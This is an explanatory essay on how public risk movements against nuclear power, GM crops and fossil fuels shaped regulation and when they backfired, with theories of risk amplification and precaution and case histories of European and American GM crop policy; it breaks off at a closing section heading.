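# How public risk movements shape technology governance and when they backfire

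## What public risk movements are and what it means for one to backfire

A public risk movement is organised campaigning by citizens and groups to restrict a technology or industry because of the harm it might do. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and fossil fuels have each prompted one, and people debating artificial intelligence now cite all three as precedents.

Similar campaigns have produced strict rules in some places and had little effect in others. Activists campaigned against GM crops in both America and Europe, but by 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of them a year and European farmers about 0.1 million, according to Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023), a history of the European protests. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in April 2023, while France built dozens despite years of demonstrations. Climate campaigners have won binding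 targets in some countries, but the world still gets most of its energy from coal, oil and gas. Some of the rules that campaigns produced may also have done more damage than the hazards that prompted them.

### The three movements

Opposition to nuclear power began as local disputes over plant sites. In 1958 residents north of San Francisco began fighting a plant at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas Fault. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, joined them, and the utility abandoned the project in 1964. From 1969 a few scientists began to object in public, which made the concern respectable. At Wyhl in southern Germany, farmers and other locals fought a plant proposed in 1971 until a court withdrew its construction licence in 1975. Their win encouraged groups near other sites in Europe and North America. Between February 1975 and April 1979 about 280,000 people took part in seven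 demonstrations at West German nuclear sites. In the United States the Clamshell Alliance organised against the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire and the Abalone Alliance against Diablo Canyon in California. Opponents' demands grew from blocking local plants to stopping all new reactors, and then to closing the working ones. The accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) each drew new people into the movement.

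Much of the American fight took place in licensing hearings. A US utility traditionally needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it, though since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. Both come from the federal regulator, which was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since. The regulator's staff review the design and the site, and outsiders may contest the application before a licensing board. A person or group that formally joins a case to do so is an *intervenor*. Intervening let small groups raise safety objections that the regulator had to answer, and it could also delay the utility.

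The campaign against nuclear weapons was a separate movement, though some groups belonged to both. It took off in 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and it targeted governments and their arsenals, not utilities. The largest anti-nuclear rally in American history, a million people in New York's Central Park in June 1982, was about weapons. Fear of the bomb probably affected how people saw reactors, but the size of a disarmament march doesn't show how much pressure there was on reactor rules.

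A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered directly in the laboratory rather than by crossbreeding. Most GM crops being grown either survive a weedkiller that would kill the ordinary variety or make their own insecticide using a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* ("Bt" crops). *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the opposition to the United States in the 1970s, although popular accounts say it began in Europe in the 1990s, after mad cow disease. Scientists and citizens were holding public debates within about a year of the first gene splicing in 1973. In the 1980s, small groups such as the Council for Responsible Genetics and the Rural Advancement Fund International developed the case against GM crops. They worried about health and the environment, and at least as much about patents on living things, corporate control of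 seed and the fate of poor farmers. A 1987 workshop in Bogève, France, drew nearly forty people from twenty-two countries and ended in a joint declaration. The public took little notice until 1996, when GM crops reached Europe. A broad coalition of environmental, consumer, religious and farming groups then pressed shops to stop selling GM products and governments to label or ban the crops. European governments' responses included a *de facto moratorium*, in which officials or governments stop granting approvals without a law declaring a halt.

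The climate movement grew up around treaty talks. In 1989 organisations mainly from Europe and the United States founded the Climate Action Network to coordinate their work on the coming negotiations. The network's *About CAN* lists its goals in the early 1990s as exchanging information, drafting policy positions and getting non-governmental groups a hearing. This was an *inside game*, meaning it sought policy change through experts, officials and company staff instead of mass public pressure. Mass protests came later, with tens of thousands marching at the Copenhagen summit in 2009. Students began pressing American universities to sell their fossil fuel shares in 2011, and Greta Thunberg started her school strike in Stockholm in August 2018. Extinction Rebellion, a British group that blocks roads, appeared that October and demanded zero emissions by 2025. Organisers counted four million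 people at the global strike of 20 September 2019. The Climate Action Network now includes more than 2,500 groups in over 130 countries, and has moved from treaty positions to calling for an end to the era of fossil fuels.

### What makes a rule good or bad

The number of rules a movement wins is a poor measure of whether it did any good. A better measure is the *quality of regulation*, meaning how well rules target the real hazard, match its size, keep the technology's benefits and change with new evidence. A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required to address evolving policy challenges* (2025), the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, similarly asks governments for rules that are adaptive, efficient and proportionate to their aims. Changing with the evidence is probably the easiest test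 to neglect, since a government that reviews an old rule may find that it never worked. The OECD's *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation* advises officials to treat every regulation as an experiment and to expect some to fail.

The refuge requirement for Bt crops passes this test. Insects that feed only on Bt plants evolve resistance to the toxin, which ruins the crop's one advantage. American regulators therefore required farmers to plant some non-Bt crop too, so that susceptible insects survive and breed with the resistant ones. The rule addresses a known hazard, and the refuge takes up only a fraction of the field. The crop stays on the market, and regulators can change the size of the refuge as they learn more. Schurman and Munro count the requirement among the restraints that activists helped bring about, so movements can produce good rules as well as bad ones.

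California's 1976 law does much worse. It barred new reactors until there was a way to dispose of their high-level waste. The aim is defensible, because the waste is hazardous and a state can reasonably refuse to accumulate waste it has nowhere to put. But the law stopped every new reactor, whatever its design, and gave up all the benefits those plants would have had. Lifting the ban depended on the federal government, which decades later still had no permanent repository. A total ban was also a crude way to deal with a storage problem, and it left the waste from existing plants where it was.

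People who dislike strict rules of this kind often blame the *precautionary principle*, the rule that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on the technology's makers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) observed that the principle has no universally accepted definition and that opinions of it range from "pointless" to essential. The European version is fairly mild on paper. In guidelines of February 2000, the European Commission asked officials to keep precautionary measures proportionate, examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrive, which covers three of the four tests. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, consumers must show the danger in most cases, though officials can decide case by case to make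 the makers show its absence. A government that follows the guidelines could still write the refuge rule but would have trouble justifying an open-ended ban, though ministers under public pressure may not follow them.

### Four kinds of backfire

A movement *backfires* when it helps cause an outcome that is worse, by its own aims or for public welfare, than what would have happened if it had not acted. The same outcome can be worse by one of these standards and better by the other. Movements can backfire in four main ways.

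A movement can backfire by turning public opinion against its cause. Protesters who block a road may persuade drivers that the whole movement is a nuisance, including members who only write to their representatives. This is an example of the *radical flank effect*, the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. Support can also rise if the extreme members make the moderates look reasonable.

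The issue can become partisan. *Partisan sorting* is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. It can hurt a movement even if most of the public still supports it, because the next government may repeal whatever this one enacts. The outcome depends heavily on *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote, regardless of which side they take. Campaigners usually want more salience. It probably helps if most voters already agree with them, but if it prompts party leaders to pick opposite sides, less attention might have served the campaigners better.

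A movement can also win poor rules, ones that fail the tests of aim, proportion, retained benefits or revisability. Sometimes campaigners ask for those rules. In other cases, a politician who needs to be seen acting picks the most visible measure over the most useful one.

Finally, there are *lost benefits*, which are the lives, health, income or environmental gains forgone because a technology was delayed, banned or made more expensive. They are easy to overlook because the people who lose out seldom know it. If a utility opens a coal plant instead of a reactor, for example, nobody can name the people who would have breathed cleaner air.

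These do not have to occur together. European GM campaigners did well on the first two counts, winning over public opinion and finding allies in several parties. Those who wanted GM crops out of European fields got nearly that. If the crops would have been safe and useful, this success left the public worse off, and the movement backfired by the other standard even though it achieved its own aims. The reverse also happens. American anti-nuclear groups failed to stop many of the plants they fought, yet in 1992 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that their pleas and protests had pushed the agency in the right direction on safety.

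Any judgement of these movements depends partly on how real the danger was, and that differed among the three. Burning fossil fuels heats the planet, and the damage grows with every tonne, so even a clumsy rule that cuts emissions averts some harm. Reactors have had serious accidents, but few of them, and the alternatives also kill people. The physical harm feared from GM crops is the hardest to find. Some thirty years after the opposition began, Schurman and Munro could point to no environmental disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and no known death from eating GM soybeans, though a count of deaths can't settle the objections to seed patents and corporate power. If climate protest turns voters against climate policy, the public loses along with the movement, whereas a backlash that turned European voters in favour of GM crops would have been a loss for the movement but might have benefited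 the public.

### Why it is hard to say what protest caused

Every claim of backfire, and every claim of success, compares what happened with what would have happened without the movement. In terms of probability, the effect of protest on an outcome is

P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest).

Suppose a utility had a 60% chance of cancelling a reactor without any protest, because demand was falling, and a 75% chance once protesters had occupied the site. The protest raised the chance of cancellation by 15 percentage points. Crediting it with 40 points, the gap between 60% and 100%, would treat the cancellation as having been certain just because it happened. A protest might even have made a cancellation less likely, although the cancellation still happened.

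In practice nobody observes either number, and the other causes tend to change at the same time as protest. Reactor costs rose and electricity demand slowed in the same years that the anti-nuclear movement grew. Accidents bring out demonstrators and alarm regulators in the same week. Such an accident is a *trigger event*, which is an accident, scandal or discovery that quickly raises public concern, whether or not it bears on the technology's actual risk. Three Mile Island did bear on the risk of reactors, but mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, which dominated European news in 1996 and 1997, had nothing to do with the safety of GM food. Harrison still dates the sharp turn in public opinion on GM food to those years.

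Press coverage rose then as well. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) relays George Gaskell's finding that attitudes soured more where coverage had grown more, whether or not the coverage was hostile. Harrison thinks the hostile tone mattered most. Either way, protesters generated some of that coverage, so it is partly a rival explanation and partly the way protest worked. The influence of Green parties is also hard to separate from that of protest. They sat in several European governments and helped the campaigners against GM food, but the German Greens had grown partly out of the anti-nuclear movement. *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (Schurman 2004) treats the structure of the food industry as a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe. If so, the same protests might have achieved much less against a different industry.

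Companies push back at the same time. An American industry targeted by a movement can lobby for *preemption*, federal law that overrides or bars state laws on the same subject. It can also fund a *super PAC*, a political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. When a bill then fails, it is hard to tell whether the movement was too weak or was strong enough to provoke an expensive defence.

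Careful researchers can disagree because they measure different things. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities* (2007), compares two studies of the American civil rights movement's effect on equal employment law. Paul Burstein counted how many members of Congress sponsored the bills and found that protest had no influence, while Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. Kolb also criticizes scholars for choosing big, famous movements. Comparisons of anti-nuclear protest kept returning to France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, and mostly ignored Denmark and Ireland, where no plant was ever built. He instead compared eighteen countries by the share of planned nuclear capacity that each never completed. This is a better way to choose cases, though eighteen is still a small number for testing ten explanations. He set unintended outcomes aside, remarking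 that hardly anyone had studied them systematically. Because backfire is mostly a matter of unintended outcomes, it is where the older literature on movements is weakest.

Researchers can use theory to identify how a protest might lead to a rule, but not how often that happens. A case history can establish who made a decision, the order of events and what worried the decision-makers, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done had there been less protest. With records on many reactors or countries, statisticians can test whether more protest went with longer licensing, higher costs or fewer plants, and can adjust for the other possible causes they have measured.

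Experiments come closest to isolating cause. A researcher who shows a protest to a random half of a sample can measure how it changed their opinions, at least for a few days, but not how it affected a law ten years later. To estimate lost benefits, economists have to model the world without the restriction, and the result depends heavily on what they assume people would have used instead. For example, the estimated loss from cancelling a reactor is very different if coal replaced it than if the electricity was never needed. Decades of surveys and roll-call votes can show when the parties moved apart and whether politicians or voters moved first, but they seldom show whether a movement caused the shift.

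## Theories of how protest and fear become regulation

Protest affects regulation indirectly, through politicians who need a reason to act, officials who draft the rules, and voters, most of whom hear about the hazard second-hand. Social scientists have proposed explanations for different parts of this process. These explanations are mostly compatible, so it helps to ask what each one rules out.

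### Three routes from protest to policy

In the simplest theory, a movement that is disruptive or well organised enough can change government policy by itself, even if it has no powerful allies and most voters are indifferent. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) calls this the direct-effect model and compares it with two others. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over voters or politicians, whose new views then lead to a change in policy. In the joint-effect model, protest doesn't have to change anyone's views, but it affects policy only when the public is already sympathetic, the movement already has allies in government, or both.

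Taking public opinion as the outside factor, and allowing a year for each step, the models look roughly like this:

- Direct: policy(t+1) = a × protest(t)
- Indirect: opinion(t+1) = b × protest(t), then policy(t+2) = c × opinion(t+1)
- Joint: policy(t+1) = d × protest(t) × opinion(t)

The letters a to d stand for the size of each effect. Under the indirect model, protest changes policy by b × c, so it achieves nothing if marches don't change public opinion or if governments ignore it. Under the joint model, the same march might achieve a lot in one year and nothing in another. A campaigner who believes the indirect model should work on persuasion, while one who believes the joint model should save some effort for when a friendly government takes office.

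The direct model is doubtful if policy follows protest only when the movement has outside support. The indirect model fails if opinion doesn't shift after protests, or if it shifted before them. The joint model is doubtful if protest works just as well against a hostile public and a hostile government. Giugni's American data weakly favour the joint model. The *Literature Review* (2026) of the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest, cites a 2007 study by Agnone that found protest had a direct effect on federal environmental laws.

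Giugni also expected a movement's success to depend on what it demanded. Governments have less freedom to act in foreign policy than in domestic policy, and they resist more when a demand affects a core interest of the state. He therefore predicted that environmental groups would have the easiest time and peace groups the hardest, with anti-nuclear groups in between.

### How a small event becomes a large fear

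None of these models explains why some hazards alarm the public and others don't. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to describe how that happens. The process starts when something goes wrong or a scientist reports a danger. Reporters, activists, agencies and friends pass the news on, each dropping some details, stressing others and adding an interpretation. People then judge what the event implies about the hazard as a whole, and some avoid the product, protest or demand new rules. These reactions cause further harm, which also becomes news and can spread to other companies, countries and technologies.

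Three Mile Island was their main example. They thought the radiation released there was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident ruined the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and turned more people against nuclear power. Operators around the world also began shutting down and restarting reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. A train crash that kills many people may cause less upheaval than a small reactor accident, because people think they understand trains, whereas the reactor accident suggests that the operators don't understand what they are running.

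The process can also reduce fear. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that Americans took too lightly. The process can affect experts too. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because Americans were worried about them, although it knew that people also breathed in a significant amount of the chemical from leaded petrol. A rule based on such an assessment would target the exposures that frightened people.

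Kasperson and colleagues don't regard all this as distortion. Engineers usually define risk as probability times harm, but the public also cares about whether people chose the risk, who bears it and whether the managers are competent. These concerns are reasonable, and even an accident that harms no one can be good evidence that the managers are incompetent.

The framework fits almost any outcome, which makes it hard to test as a whole. A strong public reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. Some of its parts can be tested, such as the proposal that a large volume of coverage raises fear whether or not the coverage is accurate. Gaskell's finding about press coverage of GM food fits this claim. A finding that concern rose only where coverage was hostile would have counted against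 it.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes a narrower mechanism based on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Suppose Ann and Bob say that a waste dump is causing cancer. Carl privately doubts it but agrees aloud because he doesn't want to seem callous. Dana hears all three neighbours, assumes they can't all be wrong and becomes sincerely afraid. Carl's agreement and Dana's fear both make the danger come to mind more easily for the next person. Activists, officials or companies can start such a cascade deliberately by publicising a vivid case.

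Their main case is Love Canal, in New York State, where a company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste and a neighbourhood later grew up around the site. The canal overflowed in 1976. Two years later a resident, Lois Gibbs, began going door to door after reading alarming newspaper stories. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two, which led other residents to ask why they had to stay. Newspapers ran front-page stories on a study of chromosome damage that reviewers later discredited, and people who questioned the alarm risked being accused of a cover-up. In 1980 an expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. In May of that year residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress also passed the Superfund law on abandoned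 waste sites that year, providing $1.6 billion over five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme.

Kuran and Sunstein consider this a costly mistake because later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But they report that the EPA was already working on a waste law before the story broke, so the panic probably had more effect on the law's timing and size than on whether it passed. The residents are also hard to blame, since officials had told pregnant women to leave.

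A cascade driven by reputation should leave a gap between what people say in public and what they say anonymously, and it should weaken quickly once a few respected people dissent. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, subjects misjudged the length of a line about a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, and far less often when one other person disagreed with the group. If people are as alarmed in private as in public, concern for reputation does not explain the alarm. Copying does not explain it either if people with good information of their own are just as frightened as everyone else. Finding a cascade does not show that the fear is wrong, because accurate warnings spread in the same way. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by getting a neglected problem onto the agenda.

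### Copying trusted politicians

In politics, people often copy their own party's positions, which political scientists call following party cues. The process begins when prominent politicians take sides on an issue where most voters have no settled view, and the news reports it. Voters adopt the positions of politicians they trust and lean away from those of politicians they dislike. Legislators then see that their own supporters have taken a side and vote to match. This produces partisan sorting, even if nobody has changed their mind about the facts.

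On this theory, who speaks for a cause can matter more than what they say. A Republican governor and a Democratic senator could read the same paragraph about nuclear waste and persuade different people. A movement that recruits a famous politician gets attention, but it also becomes associated with a party, which may lose it more support than the politician brings.

Kasperson and colleagues write that people find an independent scientist more credible than a nuclear industry press release. They add that once a risk becomes central to a political campaign, group loyalties can keep people from changing their opinions, even when new information conflicts with those opinions. Both points are about messengers in general rather than parties, so they only partly support the theory.

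Experimenters can test the theory that voters take cues from party leaders by attaching different party names to the same proposal. If the names make no difference, the theory is wrong, at least for that issue. If voters had already split before their leaders took positions, the politicians were probably following the voters. In a survey, voters who switched to a party that agrees with them can look as if they took its cues, unless researchers follow the same people over time. Cues should have the least effect on people with a strong reason of their own for an opinion, such as those who live next to a proposed reactor.

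### Why regulators fear one mistake more than the other

A regulator may lean towards delay even without protesters. The standard example is drug approval, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a useful one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by critics of the agency, argues that the first mistake is more visible. If an approved drug kills a child, the parents know what happened, reporters interview them and Congress may hold a hearing, whereas parents whose child dies for want of a drug still under review have probably never heard of it. An official who wants to keep a good reputation will therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want.

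Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, was ready to recommend approval after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug. *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, quotes Schmidt and argues that all regulators face the same pressure.

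The imbalance depends on which victims are visible, so campaigners can change it. When people with AIDS organised and made the victims of delay visible, the FDA took much more criticism than usual for withholding drugs. Campaigners against a technology do the opposite by drawing attention to the people it might hurt.

The theory's main premise is that politicians punish accidents more readily than delay, but Schmidt's remark is now out of date. In February 2026 the Senate Aging Committee held a hearing, *From Regulator to Roadblock* (2026), about FDA bureaucracy holding back innovation. In July a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) criticised the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Investors and patient groups also criticise the agency when it misses deadlines, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine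 in *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

Some regulatory delay comes from short staffing rather than public pressure. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff.

The FDA isn't too strict for every disease, either. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would do the least total harm, given how deadly each disease is. It was about 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual limit far too strict, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it somewhat too lax. Officials who simply feared approving bad drugs would not be too lax for any disease, so this looks more like one standard applied to all of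 them.

### Moral campaigners and firms that profit

Officials have good reasons to like simple standards. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle wrote that he had once assumed regulators wrote expensive rules because they didn't understand economics. After working with them, he concluded that they understood it fairly well but chose rules that made their own jobs easier rather than rules that cost society least. A uniform rule leaves less room for mistakes, is easier to enforce and causes less trouble with legislators.

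He also noticed that companies sometimes wanted to keep costly rules. His name for the theory comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they shut down legal competitors. Moral campaigners give politicians a respectable public reason to act, while firms that stand to gain provide money and lobbying. These firms also care about how the law is worded. For example, bootleggers would have opposed a ban on drinking on Sundays, although Baptists might have welcomed it.

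The theory may explain how a movement can win a law and still get a poor rule. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because western producers lost much of the advantage of selling cleaner coal. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to comply.

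In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle went further and claimed that lasting social regulation needs both groups. A lasting rule that no firm both profited from and supported would be a counterexample. In practice, it is too easy to find a bootlegger afterwards, since almost any restriction helps somebody's competitor. Yandle remarked that such alliances seem to be "everywhere". One of his examples is the timber company Weyerhaeuser, whose quarterly profit rose 81% after the government closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the spotted owl. This is evidence that Weyerhaeuser gained from the closure, but not that it lobbied for it. A fair test would look for lobbying or donations from before the rule passed.

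Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out another gap in the 1983 version, which omits voters. Voters matter because politicians need moral arguments that their own supporters will accept. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who served in several administrations, found that the moral arguments that succeed differ greatly between administrations.

### When a delay is worth its cost

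All these theories concern how a rule comes about, not whether it is a good one. The same politics can produce a good rule for one technology and a bad rule for another.

Suppose a new technology would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is some chance that it causes one terrible accident. The government could delay it for ten years and use the time to remove the danger completely. The delay costs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 lives. If p is the probability of the accident without the delay and D is the number of people it would kill, the delay saves p × D lives on average. It is therefore worthwhile when

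p > 10,000 / D.

If the accident would kill 20,000 people, p has to exceed 50%. If it would kill 10 million, p only has to exceed 0.1%.

This assumes that every death counts equally, whenever it happens, that the technology would start saving lives at once, that nothing else could save them and that the delay creates no dangers of its own. Changing the assumptions moves the thresholds:

| Assumption | Accident kills 20,000 | Accident kills 10 million |
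|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 0.1% |
| Delay removes only half the accident risk | Delay never pays | 0.2% |
| A substitute would save 400 of the 1,000 lives a year | 30% | 0.06% |
| Delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of some other disaster that kills 10 million | Delay never pays | 0.2% |

The gap between the columns is much larger than the gap between the rows. Suppose historians found that governments had delayed many technologies of the smaller kind, each with a 5% chance of an accident that would kill 20,000 people. Each delay saved 1,000 lives on average but led to 10,000 deaths, so the historians could fairly conclude that the public had been too fearful. But if a technology has the same 5% chance of an accident that kills 10 million, a delay saves 500,000 lives on average and still leads to 10,000 deaths, so applying the historians' lesson there would be a serious mistake.

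A good safety record is weak evidence against a small risk of catastrophe. If 100 technologies each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance that none did. People could then look back on 100 false alarms, even though the risk from each technology was, by the calculation above, just high enough to make a delay worthwhile.

Public fear isn't a good guide to these probabilities either. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water in vivid terms and asked people how much they would pay to remove it. The amount did not vary when the risk was ten times larger. In the example, a tenfold increase in the chance of the larger accident, from 0.03% to 0.3%, reverses the right decision.

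### The dispute over precaution

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance on whether to approve or delay a technology, because every option creates a risk. Suppose approving a technology might cause an accident and delaying it would lead to 10,000 deaths. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both. He adds in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that when the principle does seem to give clear advice, it is often because people think of one danger more easily than the others. If so, a movement that publicises one danger influences what people count as precaution.

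Defenders of precaution can reply that some harms are irreversible. A government that delays a safe technology can later allow it and get most of the benefits from then on, but it can't undo an accident that kills 10 million people. They would therefore reserve the precautionary principle for catastrophes. This concedes little, because Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, describes the principle in international treaties as a rule about catastrophes.

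Sunstein partly agrees. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. But he objects that the precaution may also lead to disaster. Banning reactors prevents reactor accidents but may add to global warming. Deaths that occur during a delay are also irreversible.

The defenders seem right when only one option could lead to catastrophe, and Sunstein seems right when both could. In the second case, people have to estimate the probabilities, however roughly. The first case still requires some minimum of evidence, or anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. In the example, each year of delay leads to 1,000 deaths, so for the larger accident an extra year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more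 than 0.01 percentage points. If nobody learns or fixes anything in that year, 1,000 people die and the accident is only postponed.

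## Case histories of the fight over genetically modified crops

Few Europeans had an opinion about GM crops before 1996, even though the European Community had passed its first law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in 1990. By the end of 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products and governments had stopped approving new GM crops.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

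In March 1996 the British government conceded that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe the same year, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The beef scandal had given people a reason to discount their governments' reassurances about GM food.

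Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. It rose in nearly every EU country, and by at least ten points in most of them.

Some EU governments began to ban approved GM crops in 1997. An EU approval was supposed to cover every member state, but a safeguard clause let a government suspend a crop it had reason to think dangerous. When the Commission approved an insect-resistant maize early that year, Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it. In April about 1.2 million Austrians, roughly a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food and crops.

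Campaigners also put pressure on food retailers. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, handed out leaflets and sought press coverage, and in March 1998 the British frozen food chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients. By the spring of 1999, other big supermarkets and manufacturers had done the same. Switching cost them little, since they could buy non-GM soya and maize elsewhere, and no chain wanted to be the last one selling something its customers distrusted.

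After October 1998, the EU approved no new GM crops for more than five years. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The Commission couldn't get applications past the national governments. This de facto moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed a Swiss company to import GM sweetcorn.

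By then the EU had the rules that the five governments wanted. A 2001 directive required more thorough risk assessment and monitoring, and limited each approval to ten years. Two 2003 regulations made sellers label food with any ingredient that was more than 0.9% GM, even a refined oil with no detectable altered DNA. Sellers also had to keep records so that officials could trace the food. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, and European farmers import a lot of GM soya for feed. Since 2015 national governments have also been able to ban GM cultivation without showing that it is dangerous, and more than half of them soon did. Europe has 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Almost all of Europe's crop is one insect-resistant maize, which farmers grow mostly in Spain.

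### Why small protests were enough

Activists wore superhero costumes to take over Monsanto's headquarters and protested naked at the World Food Summit. These stunts got a lot of press, but Harrison, whose history of the European protests is the source for much of this account, found no demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. The Austrian petition suggests that far more people agreed with the protesters than marched with them.

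Some activists destroyed GM crops in trial fields without seeking publicity. Of fifty attacks on British trials, thirty-three were covert. The activists aimed to make trials expensive and partly succeeded, since security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The attacks probably explain only part of the fall, because companies also had less reason to test crops that they could not get approved.

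The protesters had political allies. Green parties joined the French government in 1997 and the German one in 1998, and some Christian Democrats were sympathetic. A handful of countries could hold up approvals for the whole EU, so campaigners only had to persuade a few governments, and opposition was already high in the five countries that forced the halt. As national rules diverged, companies that sold across Europe came to prefer one strict rule to a patchwork of national ones. This fits Giugni's joint-effect model better than the idea that protest works by itself. In Giugni's model, protest changes policy only where the public or the government is already sympathetic.

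GM crops were also easier to reject because shoppers gained little from them. The first ones made weeds and insects easier for farmers to control, and at best made food slightly cheaper. Europeans were much more favourable to genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see the benefit. A minister who blocked a GM maize in 1998 did not deprive voters of any benefit they had noticed.

Industry money made little difference. World sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but public opinion kept moving against GM crops. Harrison also rejects the theory that environmentalists won by teaming up with protectionist farmers and firms. If that is right, the moratorium is a problem for Yandle's claim that lasting regulation needs a bootlegger as well as a Baptist. The bootleggers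 may have arrived later, though, since Europe now has a sizeable industry that sells food as GM-free and has a commercial interest in keeping the rules.

### Why American protesters achieved less

American officials had decided how to regulate GM crops before most voters had heard of them. In 1986 the White House decided that existing agencies could regulate biotechnology under existing laws, and in 1992 the FDA decided to treat GM foods much like any others unless their composition had changed significantly. Farmers adopted the seeds quickly and by 2000 were planting them on more than half of the country's soybean land. A ban would have taken the seeds away from a powerful group that was already using them, whereas European farmers had hardly started to plant them.

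American activists also had fewer places to apply pressure. Federal agencies made the decisions, and no group of states could block an approval for the whole country as five European governments had. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Harrison cites a comparison of lobbying on many issues in which American companies got their way 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%, while in Europe both succeeded about 60%. In 2012 Californians voted on whether to require labels on GM food. Opponents of labeling outspent supporters by roughly five to one, and the measure lost with nearly 49% of the vote.

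The history gives only weak support to the common explanation that Europeans are simply more cautious. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, the United States was stricter than Europe about various hazards, and a 2013 study that averaged across many technologies found no significant overall difference between the two. European attitudes to GM food also changed within about three years, which is faster than a culture usually changes.

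American campaigners did win where they could reach nervous buyers. Monsanto stopped selling an insect-resistant GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other big customers turned it down, and shelved a GM wheat in 2004, largely because farmers feared losing export markets. The potato had government approval, and American regulators were still reviewing the wheat when Monsanto dropped it. The same movement failed against GM soybeans and maize, most of which go to animal feed, oil and fuel. This contrast supports Schurman's view that the structure of the food industry mattered a great deal.

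### How much protest changed the odds

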